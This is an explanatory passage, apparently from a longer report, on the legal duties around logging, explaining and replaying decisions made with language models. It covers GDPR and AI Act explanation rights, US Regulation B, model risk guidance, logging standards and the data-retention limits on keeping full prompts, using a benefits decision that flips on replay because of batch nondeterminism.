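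datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage, which entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. This doesn't mean handing over the algorithm. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the authority or court can examine the material in private, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises.

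The office could meet this standard without rerunning the model. It would need to tell the applicant which facts it used, which rules it applied and how the model's verdict led to REFER. Kernel versions and batch shapes wouldn't help most people understand or challenge the decision. But the office can't just copy the model's written reasons into a letter, because they may not be what produced the verdict.

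Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of nearly all high-risk systems in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers cases where a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

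The Omnibus left the start date of Article 86 at 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how useful the right is before December 2027. Article 6, which classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, doesn't apply until then, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The deployer could also cite the exemption for older systems. For January's decision, the applicant would have to rely on the GDPR, because Article 86 didn't apply at the time.

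### Credit refusals and bank models in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to lenders. It doesn't cover benefits, but a bank could use the same kind of model to screen loan applications. A lender that refuses a loan must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must also give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, and the official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

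The lender must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it, the notice and any statement of reasons. It must keep them for 25 months after the notice, or 12 months for most business credit. If the lender knows it is under investigation, it must keep the records until the matter ends.

A credit report that the bank's software put in the prompt would clearly count as information used in the evaluation. The lengths of the other requests in the serving batch probably wouldn't, because the bank doesn't use them to assess the applicant, even though they can affect the rounding.

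Banks also follow supervisory guidance on model risk, the potential for losses and bad decisions from faulty or misused models. The best-known document, the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 from 2011, is out of date. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced new guidance on 17 April 2026 and rescinded the old guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the same new guidance as SR 26-2. Its covering letter, Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the agency expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

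The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the text quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Banks still have to manage the risks of these models, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that regulators' general expectations on risk management and governance continue to apply. As of July 2026, the regulators were still planning to ask for information about banks' use of such models, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

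### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards could eventually specify what providers should log. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers event logging in AI systems. It sets out common capabilities and requirements, along with an information model for structuring the logged information. In June 2026, ISO listed the standard as being in its final production steps, which take up to seven weeks. Its public summary doesn't mention reproducing outputs.

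European standards bodies are adopting the same text. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* gives June 2027 as the European version's publication date.

A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging under the AI Act. It contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. CEN-CENELEC's page *prEN 18229-1* shows that the draft went out for comment in May 2026, is due for publication in May 2027, and is not harmonised. Once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company can follow ISO/IEC 24970 voluntarily, but it can't yet rely on either text for that presumption.

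### Whether any rule demands identical outputs

Some technical writing treats repeatable output as part of legal compliance. Khatchadourian and Franco recommended small models for regulated financial work because their output was more repeatable. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a vendor's page, offers a product for meeting the article's requirements that links each output to "deterministic trace steps". The page summarises Article 12 fairly, but the article doesn't mention determinism, which is a feature of the product.

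| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must keep | For how long | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | At least six months | Traceability |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems | No specified records | No specified period | Explanation |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Controllers | No specified records | No longer than necessary | Explanation and safeguards |
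| Regulation B | US lenders | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months, or 12 for most business credit | Specific reasons |

SR 26-2 isn't in the table because it leaves out generative models altogether.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring repeatability in Articles 9 and 15. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects". A system whose accuracy stayed at 90% would arguably meet the accuracy requirement even if different applicants got the wrong result on each run. Article 9 also requires testing for consistent performance, but against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, which would make little sense if repeated runs had to produce identical outputs.

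Article 15(4) could apply to the batch problem more directly. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies, including those that arise in the environment where they operate. A regulator could reasonably count decisions that change with server traffic as inconsistencies. The provider would then have to take technical or organisational measures, which might mean using batch-invariant kernels or sending near-ties to a caseworker.

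The instructions for a high-risk system must also describe known circumstances that may affect its accuracy or robustness. A provider that has measured a 2% flip rate between batches would struggle to justify omitting it.

These texts therefore don't require bit-identical outputs. A contract, a court order or a rule for a particular industry still could. A provider may also choose repeatable serving because it makes it easier to show that it has met its other duties.

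### When the replay gives the opposite decision

Suppose the auditor reruns January's application in June, in a different serving batch, and gets APPROVE instead of REFER. The two replies first differ at token 49, where there was a near-tie. Under the GDPR, the applicant's rights depend first on whether REFER was a solely automated decision with a significant effect. It probably was not such a decision, because the sample record shows that a caseworker reviewed the file two days later and approved it.

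The answer could change if caseworkers almost always confirmed the model's result. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the Court's 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA*. The Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a court could treat REFER as an automated decision if the caseworker's review were a formality.

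If the right to an explanation applies, the office must explain its January decision. Under the Court's phrase "actually applied", it cannot rerun the model in June and send the applicant the new reasons. A US lender would face the same limit, because its reasons must describe the factors behind the original refusal.

No published ruling settles whether the office must also disclose that the decision was unstable. Disclosure would serve the Court's aim of letting people challenge decisions, because an applicant who knew that server traffic could have changed the result would have a stronger case for a review. But the rounding isn't a use of the applicant's data in any ordinary sense, and an explanation full of technical detail would be less intelligible.

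The argument for disclosure is much stronger if the office judged 25 applications in one prompt, because the other applicants' files were then part of the input. The procedure actually applied was to judge the claim alongside those files. If the office told the applicant only that a higher income had led to REFER, it would omit the other files' possible influence.

The APPROVE from the replay doesn't entitle the applicant to payment, and the original REFER isn't automatically unlawful. The eligibility rules determine entitlement, so a caseworker has to apply them to the file. If the first difference between the two runs occurred at a large margin, the caseworker's review wouldn't be enough, because the difference could point to a fault that affected other people. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a provider with reason to think its system doesn't comply must correct it. A deployer that sees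 a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

### Keeping full inputs and deleting personal data

An exact replay needs the full prompt, and a prompt that includes a benefits file may contain medical, family and financial details. Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimisation) and allows the controller to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Article 5 also requires the controller to be able to show that it complies, which is hard without records.

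The AI Act doesn't override these limits, because its six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Outside biometric identification, Article 12 doesn't expressly require logs to contain the full text of an input, so the conflict with data protection limits comes mostly from the office's own wish to rerun decisions. Under Recital 64 of the GDPR, a controller should not keep personal data solely to be able to answer possible future requests. The office therefore needs another purpose for keeping full prompts, such as handling appeals or checking for errors, and a retention period that fits that purpose.

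Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, but the office can refuse if it still needs the data to meet a legal obligation, carry out a public task or deal with legal claims. The office may therefore refuse an applicant who asks for deletion in March, while the appeal period is running. Under Article 18, if the office no longer needs the file but the applicant needs it for a legal claim, the applicant can require the office to keep it and restrict other uses.

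Suppose national law gives applicants 12 months to appeal. The office could delete its records in stages:

| Part of the record | When the office deletes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reply and leading logits | After 12 months, or at the end of any appeal | The applicant or auditor may need them |
| Batch trace for the decision | At the same time as the prompt | It can't support a replay without the prompt |
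| Result, rule versions and caseworker's changes | At the end of the legal period for benefit records | The office must account for its payments |
| Hashes of the prompt and reply | At the same time as the result | They can confirm whether a surviving copy is genuine |

The hashes can still count as personal data while the office can link them to an applicant, so they need a deletion date too. The office can delete the weights and software once no stored prompt requires them for replay.

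It is harder to justify storing other people's text that was in the same serving batch. Where a record of batch shapes is enough to replay a decision, storing that text would fail the necessity test. Keeping prompts separate also prevents one applicant's erasure request from blocking the replay of other people's decisions.
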